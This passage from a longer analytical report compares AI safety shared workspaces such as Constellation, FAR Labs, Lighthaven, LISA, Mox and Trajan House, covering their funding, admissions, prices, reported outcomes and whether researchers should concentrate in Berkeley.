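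Astra also gives newcomers an adviser with a reason to read their work, which a desk in an open office does not. Among the retailer's software engineers, young and new staff gained the most from sitting with teammates who reviewed their code. An Astra fellow and adviser are more like those teammates than like two strangers at neighbouring desks. But advisers give up some of their research time, just as the retailer's senior engineers gave up time for their own work.

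For experienced researchers, the evidence on a stay of three to six months is less clear. Labs that became neighbours at Jussieu took at least two years to publish together more often, and a visiting fellow will have left long before then. But Catalini concluded that being close mainly helps people find each other. If so, a visitor might meet a collaborator in Berkeley and continue the project from home. Constellation could find out by asking fellows, a year after they leave, who they are working with and where they met.

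### Constellation's aims and its closeness to AI companies

The Constellation Institute now aims to reduce the risk of three kinds of catastrophe: people permanently losing control of civilisation to AI, mass deaths or extinction, and authoritarian rule that cannot be removed. It tries to do this by placing people in influential jobs, helping founders start organisations, helping existing organisations grow, and bringing different parts of the field together. One programme invites senior decision-makers to the building to learn about AI risks. In the early hiring post, Redwood described a much narrower purpose, to help a few like-minded organisations exchange ideas.

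The institute's research managers also support the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Fellowship. This puts Constellation closer to the two companies than Lightcone wanted to be by the time it closed its office. Habryka and Pace said they closed it partly because people had gone from there to OpenAI and Anthropic. Constellation presents such moves as successes when the jobs are in safety.

Either view could be right about a particular person. Someone who joins a company and persuades it to delay a dangerous model has reduced the risk, while someone who mostly helps it release products sooner may have increased it. A fellowship attached to a company also gives outside researchers access to people and knowledge they could not easily find elsewhere, but fellows who hope for a job there may avoid research that would embarrass the company. An independent host could let fellows publish criticism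 without the company's approval, though those who want to work there would still have a reason to hold back.

As Constellation grew, outsiders began to treat it as the centre of the field. *Open Thread 406*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, called it "an office building that hosts much of the Bay Area AI safety ecosystem". *El miedo a que la IA acabe con la humanidad* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, drew on a *Wall Street Journal* report and described the building as the headquarters of people who warn of an AI apocalypse. It credited this network with influencing Anthropic's culture and the debate about regulation.

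Xataka's account makes it hard to separate the influence of the Constellation building from that of the community around it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, the year Redwood began its research, so its founders must have formed most of their views before Constellation could have affected them. Much of the influence Xataka describes came from people who had known each other for years. The building may now help them coordinate, but a shared office also contains people who disagree about what AI companies and governments should do.

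### FAR Labs and its anchor organisations

FAR (now written FAR.AI) opened FAR Labs downtown in March 2023, continuing part of the Lightcone Offices under a new host. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) listed FAR, AI Impacts and MATS among the users of FAR Labs. FAR and AI Impacts had been two of Lightcone's three resident organisations, and the MATS scholars had been its largest seasonal group.

About six months after FAR Labs opened, FAR AI reported approximately 30 members, most of them from four anchor organisations, and invited others to apply, aiming for 40 to 50. FAR Labs had about 40 members by December 2023, and *Co-working Space Manager*, a job advert from 2025, gives the number as "over 40". It therefore reached its intended size within a year and stayed there, while Constellation's weekly numbers doubled between its two adverts.

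An anchor organisation makes a new office easier to fill, because a single agreement can bring in ten people who already know each other. But if the organisation leaves, the office loses its fees while the rent stays the same. MATS now has its own offices in Berkeley and London, so FAR may already have had to deal with this.

FAR is itself an anchor, and it grew from 12 full-time staff at the end of 2023 to more than 30 in 2025. If all of them worked at FAR Labs and counted as users, their share of users would have risen from 30 per cent to around 75 per cent. The true share is probably lower, because some staff may work elsewhere. If FAR's staff keep filling more of the desks, FAR will eventually have to choose between them and outsiders, which Lightcone never had to do.

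Individuals and organisations can apply to FAR Labs for a long membership or a short visit. According to FAR's *Programs* page, visitors can stay free for up to four weeks, and the price of longer memberships is meant to cover the office's costs. In 2023, FAR said that the office ran at cost or at a slight loss, and that it hoped members would eventually cover all of the office's costs.

A free period followed by a fee addresses two of the problems at Lightcone. The host and the visitor can see whether they suit each other before either commits, which would have helped with people whom Lightcone excluded for seeming awkward. The fee, which starts after four weeks, gives someone who hardly uses the desk a reason to give it up. FAR does not describe the free visits as a test, so the first benefit depends on whether it uses them as one.

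The full cost could be high for someone without an employer. Lightcone spent about $2,900 a month on each of its 40 weekly users, a figure that would have been $2,300 at the lower rent Habryka thought possible. If FAR Labs costs the same for each member, a MATS scholar on the 2022 stipend of about $6,400 a month would have to spend 36 to 45 per cent of it on membership. For an organisation that pays a researcher $150,000 a year, the same fee would equal 18 to 23 per cent of the salary. FAR may have found cheaper space, and a grant can include money for a desk. But the calculation helps explain why an office that tries to cover its costs would depend on organisations and expect only a handful of independent members.

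Open Philanthropy's $280,000 grant for FAR Labs came to $7,000 for each of 40 members, which was too little to keep the office free for long. It probably helped most early on, when FAR had to pay for furniture and empty desks. Open Philanthropy still supports many of the people who use the office, because it funds the organisations that pay for them to work there. Those organisations can spend the money on something else if they decide it would help their staff more.

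FAR's services are otherwise close to Lightcone's, with lunch and dinner every day, adjustable desks, call booths and a room for events. Members also have lunchtime talks, workshops and a weekly seminar with outside speakers. In 2023 FAR planned to add training in research skills and in building and managing teams. That could help small research groups whose founders have never managed anyone, and it would give people from different organisations something to do together.

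### Lighthaven as a workspace

Lighthaven mainly hosts events and programmes, and few people work there permanently. When Lightcone defended the campus to a reader in early 2025, it put their number at 10 to 20, compared with about 100 people at the old office, and pointed out that the campus charges its users.

The reduction is smaller than it appears from those numbers, because only about 40 people came to the old office in a typical week. If Lighthaven's residents are there most of the time, they should be compared with those 40, which means Lightcone provides a regular workplace for a quarter to half as many people as before, including its own team.

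Pace's 2023 idea of a permanent festival with a small office was almost the same plan, so the distinction predates Lightcone's defense of the campus by two years. Lighthaven also solves the practical problems Pace complained about. Its staff can work on one site, try a different kind of event each month, and meet people for a few days before offering them anything more.

Having fewer residents addresses much of Habryka's worry about helping the community indiscriminately. Lightcone can get to know 10 to 20 residents well and judge their work for itself, whereas it admitted many of the old office's users because other people thought well of them. If it loses confidence in one resident, it can stop supporting that person without closing the whole space.

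But most people who use Lighthaven are not residents. A programme there can bring in dozens of newcomers who later join AI companies, as the old office did, and Lightcone cannot get to know them all. The number of residents does not measure this effect.

Charging for the campus reduces the problem. An organiser who pays the full price could have spent the money on a hotel instead, so Lightcone helps the event only to the extent that Lighthaven is better than the hotel. By Habryka's argument about amplifying a community, Lightcone amplifies a paying customer less than someone with a free desk. Lightcone can use the income for work it believes in and give discounts to the projects it most wants to help.

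However, Lightcone built the campus because it believes that the right place can help people talk and think much better. If so, Lighthaven also improves events that have bad effects, even when the organiser pays in full. Lightcone's reply is therefore convincing about its residents but incomplete about its events. A fuller answer would explain which programmes Lightcone refuses at any price, and where their participants go afterwards.

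### The results that the hosts report

Constellation makes the most specific claim about results. It reports in its adverts that dozens of participants in its programmes have gone on to safety-focused jobs at METR (which tests what AI systems can do), Redwood, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, and the American and British government AI safety institutes. It also believes its network of AI safety researchers is the strongest and most productive in the world.

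Constellation is the source of both claims and gives no comparison group for either. "Dozens" could be most of its former participants or a small minority. The adverts that mention 100 and 200 weekly users contain the same sentence about jobs, so the figure does not show whether placements rose as the office grew. Constellation counts jobs at non-profits, companies and governments together, although a critic like Habryka would welcome some of these jobs and regret others.

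Constellation chose its fellows because they were already promising. Suppose 60 of 100 fellows found a job in AI safety, but so did 45 of 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place. Constellation could then take credit for about 15 of the 60 jobs. Even 15 might be too many, because employers would probably have hired other people for those jobs. The programme would still have done some good if its fellows were better at the jobs than the people who would otherwise have been hired.

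The praise on Constellation's website has similar limits. Jaime Sevilla, who directs Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, wrote that "every lunch sparks rich discussions about AI's future". That is believable, and a forecaster would find such discussions directly useful, but the long-standing Lightcone user who thought strategy and forecasting took up far too many conversations might have valued them less. Another quotation comes from an employee of Redwood, which founded Constellation.

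FAR reports its own achievements in more detail than those of FAR Labs members. It had produced 13 academic papers by the end of 2023 and more than 40 by 2025. These show that FAR is productive, but its researchers might have written nearly all of them even if they had worked in a private office. To show that FAR Labs helps, FAR would need to report whether members from other organisations received useful criticism, found collaborators or changed their plans because of someone they met there.

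Both hosts could collect better evidence with little extra work. The 2025 advert for FAR's manager listed tracking how people used the space and how satisfied they were among the duties, and Constellation's site operations lead was expected to monitor the use of desks and meeting rooms. A host can use these records to decide how many desks to buy. To learn whether the office improves research, the same staff would also have to ask users what they had learned and from whom, and keep track of people the office turned away.

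The table compares the four workspaces. The Lightcone figures are for 2022, when the office was fully running, and the others are the latest available.

| | Lightcone Offices | Constellation | FAR Labs | Lighthaven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Lightcone's trial in a WeWork, 2021 to 2023 | Redwood project for longtermist organisations, now an independent charity | Opened by FAR in March 2023 | Lightcone's campus on the site of a hotel it bought in 2022 |
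| Size | About 40 keycard users a week; over 100 with access | Over 200 people a week (June 2026) | Over 40 people (2025) | 10 to 20 permanent residents, plus people at events |
| Main users | Independent researchers, three resident organisations, MATS scholars | Staff of dozens of organisations, fellows, visitors | Staff of anchor organisations, some independent researchers | Participants in events and programmes |
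| Admission | Short application, often judged by good standing in the community | Fellowships, an incubator and selected long-term users | Applications from individuals and organisations | Bookings for events; a small group of residents whom Lightcone wants to support |
| Price to users | Free | Fellowships are funded; some organisations have paid rent | Free for up to four weeks, then priced to cover costs | Fees, with discounts for projects Lightcone favours |
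| Funding | Mostly Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with FTX money in 2022 | $22.95 million in grants from Open Philanthropy, plus rent | Membership fees and a $280,000 grant from Open Philanthropy | Loan from Tallinn to buy the site; fees from bookings |
| Programmes | Space for MATS; talks and exercises run by users | Astra, visiting fellowships, Generator Residency, incubator, seminars | Seminars, workshops and short visits | Conferences, workshops and longer programmes |
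| Results reported by the host | Mixed impressions from staff and interviews | "Dozens" of participants in safety jobs | Membership numbers and FAR's own papers | Confidence in the residents it supports |

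## Shared workspaces in other cities

The Lightcone Offices, Constellation and FAR Labs all opened in downtown Berkeley, but many people who want to work on AI safety cannot or will not move there. Hosts in other cities have copied much of the Berkeley design, with desks, meals and talks in one building, but have changed who pays and whom they admit.

### LISA in London

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened in September 2023, six months after the Lightcone Offices closed. Its founders included Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, two directors of MATS. Smith had earlier worked in operations at Lightcone. LISA was still running in the summer of 2026, when ARENA, a machine learning course for people moving into AI safety, held its eighth programme there.

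In early 2025, LISA's resident organisations included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Six programmes also used the office, including ARENA, Catalyze Impact and an extension of MATS. Individual users came from more than 50 other organisations and universities. LISA had five full-time staff.

LISA's founders wrote on the EA Forum that they most wanted to help the many strong new researchers who finished MATS or a relevant doctorate and then found no job in AI safety, because existing organisations had few openings. LISA could give them colleagues and a desk while they looked for work or started something new. It also helped with visas and housing, and planned to receive grants on behalf of new groups that had not yet set up a legal entity. Someone who had never studied AI safety would get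 less from LISA. Arcadia Impact, which runs another London office, aims its events at students and young professionals who are new to the field.

LISA's research director, its operations director and the leaders of its member organisations decide who gets in. They look for humility, curiosity and either a record of good research or a convincing reference. They also ask MATS mentors, doctoral supervisors and employers for advice. This gives them far more information than Lightcone got from its short form, and the member organisations have a reason to choose people their own staff will find useful. But the members could turn away a rival, or someone whose approach they think is hopeless. LISA's founders wanted to support many approaches because nobody knows which will work, and a panel of existing tenants may not be the best way to do that.

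According to LISA's *Membership overview*, visiting members mainly work elsewhere and come in occasionally. Organisations can reserve fixed desks or private offices and run programmes in the building. LISA can withdraw anyone's membership at its discretion, including that of a single employee of a member organisation.

### Who pays for LISA

About six months after opening, LISA published three possible budgets for the next year. The basic one, $1.22 million, covered staff and a minimal office with room for 120 researchers, or about $10,000 each. The second, $2.28 million, added subsidised desks for individuals and new organisations. The third, $3.74 million, added ten research fellowships at about $100,000 each. The fellowships account for only about $1 million of that $1.46 million increase, so the third budget must have included other costs too.

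Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants paid for the first six months. Lightcone had launched Lightspeed Grants in 2023, so it was helping to fund an office for researchers in London within months of giving up its own. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a grant of £1,268,000 in March 2025, after earlier grants of £640,000 and £563,600. The three grants total about $3.2 million.

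LISA also charges its users. On a price list from around 2025, a hot desk (any free desk in the shared area) cost £30 a day, £120 a week or £450 a month. A dedicated space cost £648 a month, and weekday lunch and dinner cost another £340. These prices include VAT, the British sales tax, and LISA may reduce them for people who could not otherwise afford to do leading research.

The daily price suits people who come in occasionally. Someone who works at LISA two days a week pays about £260 a month and doesn't need a monthly membership.

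After tax, LISA keeps £375 (roughly $490) of the monthly price of a hot desk, a little under 60 per cent of what each place cost in the basic budget. The actual shortfall per place may be smaller because several occasional users can share one desk, but donors still cover a good part of the cost.

### What ARENA's participants thought of LISA

The best published figures on LISA come from ARENA, which surveyed its participants before the course and again on the last day. In early 2026, 29 participants rated the value of being at LISA at 9.9 out of 10 on average. That summer, the average from 26 participants was 9.4. Of these, 21 gave it a 10, so the other five averaged about 7. Four people said the office was too crowded to concentrate easily, though others liked how lively it was.

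Participants repeatedly said they learned most about the wider field at lunch and dinner. Two had entered hiring processes as a direct result of their five weeks at ARENA and LISA. Six had full-time AI safety jobs waiting for them, but they had all received their offers before the course began.

These ratings are good evidence that newcomers enjoy LISA and feel they benefit, but weak evidence of how much it helps, because the participants had no other venue to compare it with and were finishing an intense course among new friends. ARENA also wants to keep using the office. The summer participants guessed that learning the material on their own would have taken 9.6 weeks, almost twice as long as the course, but the teaching probably accounts for most of the time saved. One of them thought the main benefit was structure and motivation.

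ARENA could learn more by asking participants three months later which people from outside the course they are still in touch with and whether they met those people at LISA. It could also run one cohort in an ordinary rented office, though few organisers would want to give up a venue their participants rate so highly.

LISA's own claims need more caution. Its appeal lists five papers whose authors mostly worked from its office. Four appeared in September 2023, the month LISA opened, so the authors must have done most of the research earlier, perhaps in space that MATS then used in London. Henry Sleight, who was also on LISA's advisory board, wrote in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations* that a MATS programme "would not have been possible without LISA" and that many scholars had found collaborators there.

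One scholar's account in LISA's *Testimonials Individual Researchers* is more useful because it explains how the office helped. The scholar describes taking up a more experienced researcher's idea, which the researcher had no time to pursue, to use sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking down a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The researcher became the scholar's mentor, the two wrote an early paper on the method, and Anthropic offered the scholar a job. The scholar thought this very unlikely to have happened without access to LISA's space. Supporters of shared offices hope that senior people's spare ideas will reach others who have time for them, as happened here. But LISA chose which testimonials to publish, and one success doesn't show how often this happens.

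### Mox in San Francisco

Mox opened in San Francisco in February 2025 with a much wider mix of users. According to *Fundraising for Mox*, it was founded to bring effective altruists and AI safety researchers together with the city's technology companies and AI labs. About six weeks after opening, it had more than 40 members on two floors. A year later, it had 183 members and filled four floors, with 15 private offices and room for over 300 desks.

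Mox looks for people who expect AI to transform the world, have a clear view of what would make that go well, and are working on a project that fits it. They do not have to agree with each other. Its tenants have included a group working on animal welfare, a company that secures computing hardware, and another that is building "a preschool for robots". Mox wants to keep choosing tenants for its private offices by fit, even when someone else would pay more.

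This variety could be useful, since the start-ups that Roche and colleagues studied learned most from neighbours in different markets. But an alignment researcher may have little to ask a robotics company. Mox mainly offers "a high density of collegial interactions", and its evidence that these help consists of comments from a members' survey.

Mox has no single anchor organisation, unlike FAR Labs, which has FAR. Its regular income is about $100,000 a month, from memberships, private offices and outside fellowships. It spends about $130,000 a month, with 35 to 40 per cent going to staff and a similar share to the building, and donors make up the difference. In early 2026 it had only a few months of cash left, but by 16 March it had raised the $450,000 it needed.

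Mox expects to break even by the end of 2026, when it thinks expenses will be about $160,000 a month. It forecast that monthly revenue would grow by $10,000 to $15,000 a month for another three to six months. Three months of growth at the low rate would bring revenue to only $130,000 a month. To break even, Mox needs four months of growth at the high rate or six at the low one, so the plan is possible but leaves little room for slow growth in the spring.

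Newcomers mostly arrive through programmes that rent space at Mox. In Mox's first year, these programmes included a research fellowship for 17 people from other disciplines and an eight-week course for 12 video creators. Mox also lets staff of 19 partner organisations come in free, with a limit of two visits a month when the scheme was announced. The partners include MIRI, Redwood and FAR, whose staff have desks in Berkeley and can use Mox to work near the laboratories for a day.

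### Trajan House in Oxford

Trajan House depends more on resident organisations. It opened in 2021 under Effective Ventures, a charity that housed many effective altruism projects, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has run it since August 2025. CEA's 2026 update *Trajan House* names CEA itself and the research group Forethought as the two anchors. About fifty people from organisations other than CEA work in the building, according to *Asher Benter*, CEA's profile of the building's manager.

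Most of the Centre's users have assigned desks in rooms for three to seven people, and everyone can eat lunch in a large cafeteria. Bernstein and Turban found that staff at two companies talked less face to face after moving into open-plan offices, so small rooms and a shared lunch may be a better design than one big room. Independent researchers can apply for a desk, and newcomers can come for a fellowship or a short visit. In June 2026 the Centre planned to bring in many more visitors than usual, for stays of a few days to a few weeks.

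Donors have paid much of the cost of office space in Oxford. Open Philanthropy gave $776,271 towards an office that the Centre would share with three research groups, two of which later worked at Trajan House. It gave a further £244,000 (Open Philanthropy, *Effective Ventures Foundation*, 2023) and, a year later, $500,000 (Open Philanthropy, *Effective Ventures Foundation*, 2024), both for an office in Oxford, probably the same one. Open Philanthropy also funded a tenant, giving £14,500 to the Oxford AI Safety Initiative, a local group, to cover its fees for a shared office.

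Trajan House shows how much an office can depend on its main tenants. It was once so full that the Centre for Effective Altruism planned a second building for 150 to 200 people, according to the Centre's undated job advert *Operations Team*. The Future of Humanity Institute, one of the main tenants, closed in 2024. GovAI, which studies AI policy, also left, and its *Annual Report 2025* describes an experiment with offering co-working space at its new London office. Trajan House now has room for another three to five organisations.

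### Cambridge and Blackpool

In Cambridge, England, Meridian offers shared workspace for AI safety. Members of a local group, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH), read papers together, meet visiting researchers and get priority for the group's office, according to CAISH's *Membership Application*. A student who takes a desk there will already know some of the people in the office, whereas newcomers at the Lightcone Offices often had to build those relationships from scratch.

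The Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR), originally called the EA Hotel, provides bedrooms as well as workspace in Blackpool, a seaside town in the north of England. Greg Colbourn, an effective altruist, bought the hotel in 2018 and offered free lodging and meals to people studying or working on their own projects. Donors pay most of the cost, and guests apply with a plan for their work. The centre doesn't need an anchor organisation because its guests live there.

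For someone without a salary, a cheap room can matter more than a free desk. In 2022 a room near the Berkeley offices cost $1,600 to $1,800 a month, while Lightcone spent about $1,160 on each person with access to its office. A newcomer there got the desk for free but had to pay for the room. A guest in Blackpool, however, is hours from the London laboratories and will meet few senior researchers by chance, so Blackpool suits someone who needs six months to study or finish a piece of writing better than someone who needs a mentor.

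In an ordinary office, lodging also affects how well people get to know each other. ARENA housed its early 2026 cohort in a block near LISA, and participants liked being able to spend evenings together. The summer cohort had a 40-minute commute, and several participants thought a closer building would have brought the group together more.

### Testing demand in Boston

Organisers who wanted to open an office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, published pictures of a building they had in mind, with a form for people to register their interest. They hoped to attract professionals in AI safety, policy and security, as well as students, professors and remote organisations without an office of their own. They had not signed a lease when they published the form, and whether they went ahead depended partly on the response.

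Lightcone instead opened its office first. Three months of running it would have cost about $350,000 at its ordinary rate, while a form costs almost nothing. But people can fill in a form without meaning to come. If 100 people in Boston had signed up and come as often as Lightcone's users did in 2022, between 29 and 40 would have been there in a typical week. The range depends on whether 140 or 100 people had access to Lightcone's office. The organisers could have gauged demand more reliably by asking for a deposit or renting a few rooms for a month.

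Mox's approach falls between the two. It opened on two floors, signed up paying members and later took the other two floors. If the landlord allows a host to expand in stages, the host can test demand with real users while risking much less than the cost of a full building.

### What a place costs in each city

The table converts pounds at $1.30, the rate at which Open Philanthropy converted its 2025 grant to LISA.

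| Workspace | Period | What the figure measures | Amount per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Offices, Berkeley | 2022 | Cost per person with access, including meals | $1,160 |
| Lightcone Offices, Berkeley | 2022 | Cost per weekly user, including meals | $2,900 |
| LISA, London | 2024 | Basic budget per place, if all 120 are full | $850 |
| LISA, London | About 2025 | Price of a hot desk and meals, including tax | £790 ($1,030) |
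| LISA, London | About 2025 | Price of a dedicated space and meals, including tax | £988 ($1,280) |
| Mox, San Francisco | Early 2026 | Cost per member, including events | $710 |
| Mox, San Francisco | Early 2026 | Cost per person there on a typical day, including events | $1,600 to $2,600 |

The basic LISA budget, which makes London look cheaper than Berkeley, assumes a full office. With 80 users, LISA would have cost about $1,270 per user, more than Lightcone spent per person with access. Mox's low costs are more surprising, because San Francisco is expensive and Mox also ran 377 events in its first year. Mox has 50 to 80 users on a typical day and must have more over a week, so its cost per weekly user is lower than the last row suggests and probably well below Lightcone's. Mox credits its low costs to a small team and good deals on rent and furniture, while Lightcone paid extra for a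 flexible rental and for everyone's meals. How hosts run their offices therefore seems to affect costs at least as much as the city does.

### Should researchers concentrate in Berkeley?

The main reason to move to Berkeley is that many people in the field are already there. Constellation alone has over 200 users a week. Newcomers gain most from sitting near experienced researchers, and if those researchers spread across several cities, each newcomer will meet fewer of them.

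A large hub also allows more chance meetings, in theory. Two hundred people in one place form 19,900 possible pairs, while four groups of 50 form only 4,900 in total. But if the 200 are spread evenly over five floors of one building, as Constellation's users may be, only 3,900 pairs share a floor, slightly fewer than in four single-floor offices in different cities. The large hub therefore allows more chance meetings only if its users mix across floors.

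Being near the AI laboratories is a weaker reason to choose Berkeley in particular. OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, which is why the founder of Mox opened there. LISA's founders chose London partly because it was the only city outside the Bay Area where Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had offices. The case for London has since become stronger. *OpenAI secures first permanent London office to support growing UK presence* (UKTN, 2026) reports that OpenAI has taken a building in King's Cross that can hold up to 544 people and is due to open in 2027. OpenAI also plans to make London its largest research hub outside the United States, according to the same article.

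London also has the British government. LISA's founders pointed out that researchers and policymakers there were within half an hour of each other, and Apollo Research worked with the government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. One commenter on the founders' post worked on policy and often had to visit four or five places in London in a day. A central office where everyone could meet would have saved much of that travel. Someone whose work depends on persuading British officials may therefore be better off in London than in Berkeley.

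Moving to Berkeley is not a real option for many people, because they cannot get an American visa or do not want to leave a partner or family. LISA's founders believed that London had many capable researchers and engineers in this position. They also gave easier immigration as a reason why MATS regularly brought groups to London. Mox is trying to solve the same problem with a fellowship that would bring foreign experts to San Francisco on J-1 visas, which are for cultural and professional exchange. Its staff think this is the most valuable thing they can do in 2026. An office in London can still help people who never apply to a visa programme, which can help only a few dozen people at a time.

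Rent is a weaker argument for the other big cities. ARENA moved its summer cohort 40 minutes from LISA partly because group lodging in London is so expensive in summer. Blackpool is cheap because few people in the field live nearby, so guests save money but give up much of what draws researchers to a hub.

In its case for Oxford, the Centre for Effective Altruism argues that existential risk, longtermism and AI governance all began there as speculative research, and that the city still has the academic density, intellectual freedom and "focus over pace" that made this possible. This history supports the idea that important work can start far from the laboratories. It is weaker evidence about Oxford today, because the Future of Humanity Institute, which was central to that work, no longer exists. Still, researchers who told Habryka that they thought better outside Berkeley might find a slower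 city useful.

Catalini concluded that proximity mainly helps people find each other. If so, a researcher could meet collaborators during three months in Berkeley and keep working with them from an office in London. Mox's free visits, LISA's visiting memberships and the June programme at Trajan House make such trips easier.

More hubs could also reduce the danger that one local culture dominates the field. Suppose a funder asks ten researchers in one city about a proposal and averages their estimates. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is only as accurate as that of 1.8 independent advisers. If five of the ten work in another city, and the correlation between cities is only 0.1, the figure rises to 2.9. If the correlation between cities is 0.4, it rises only to 2.0, so the second city adds very little.

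London may be closer to the second case than its distance from California suggests. *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, LISA's entry in the Charity Commission's register, lists Kidd and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR, among LISA's five trustees. Many of LISA's users come through MATS, and its largest known donor also paid for Constellation and FAR Labs. These links help people in London learn quickly from Berkeley, but they make it more likely that researchers in both cities will favour the same ideas. A donor who wants independent opinions would do better to support a few hosts whose leaders and other donors are outside this group, even if those hosts are in Berkeley.
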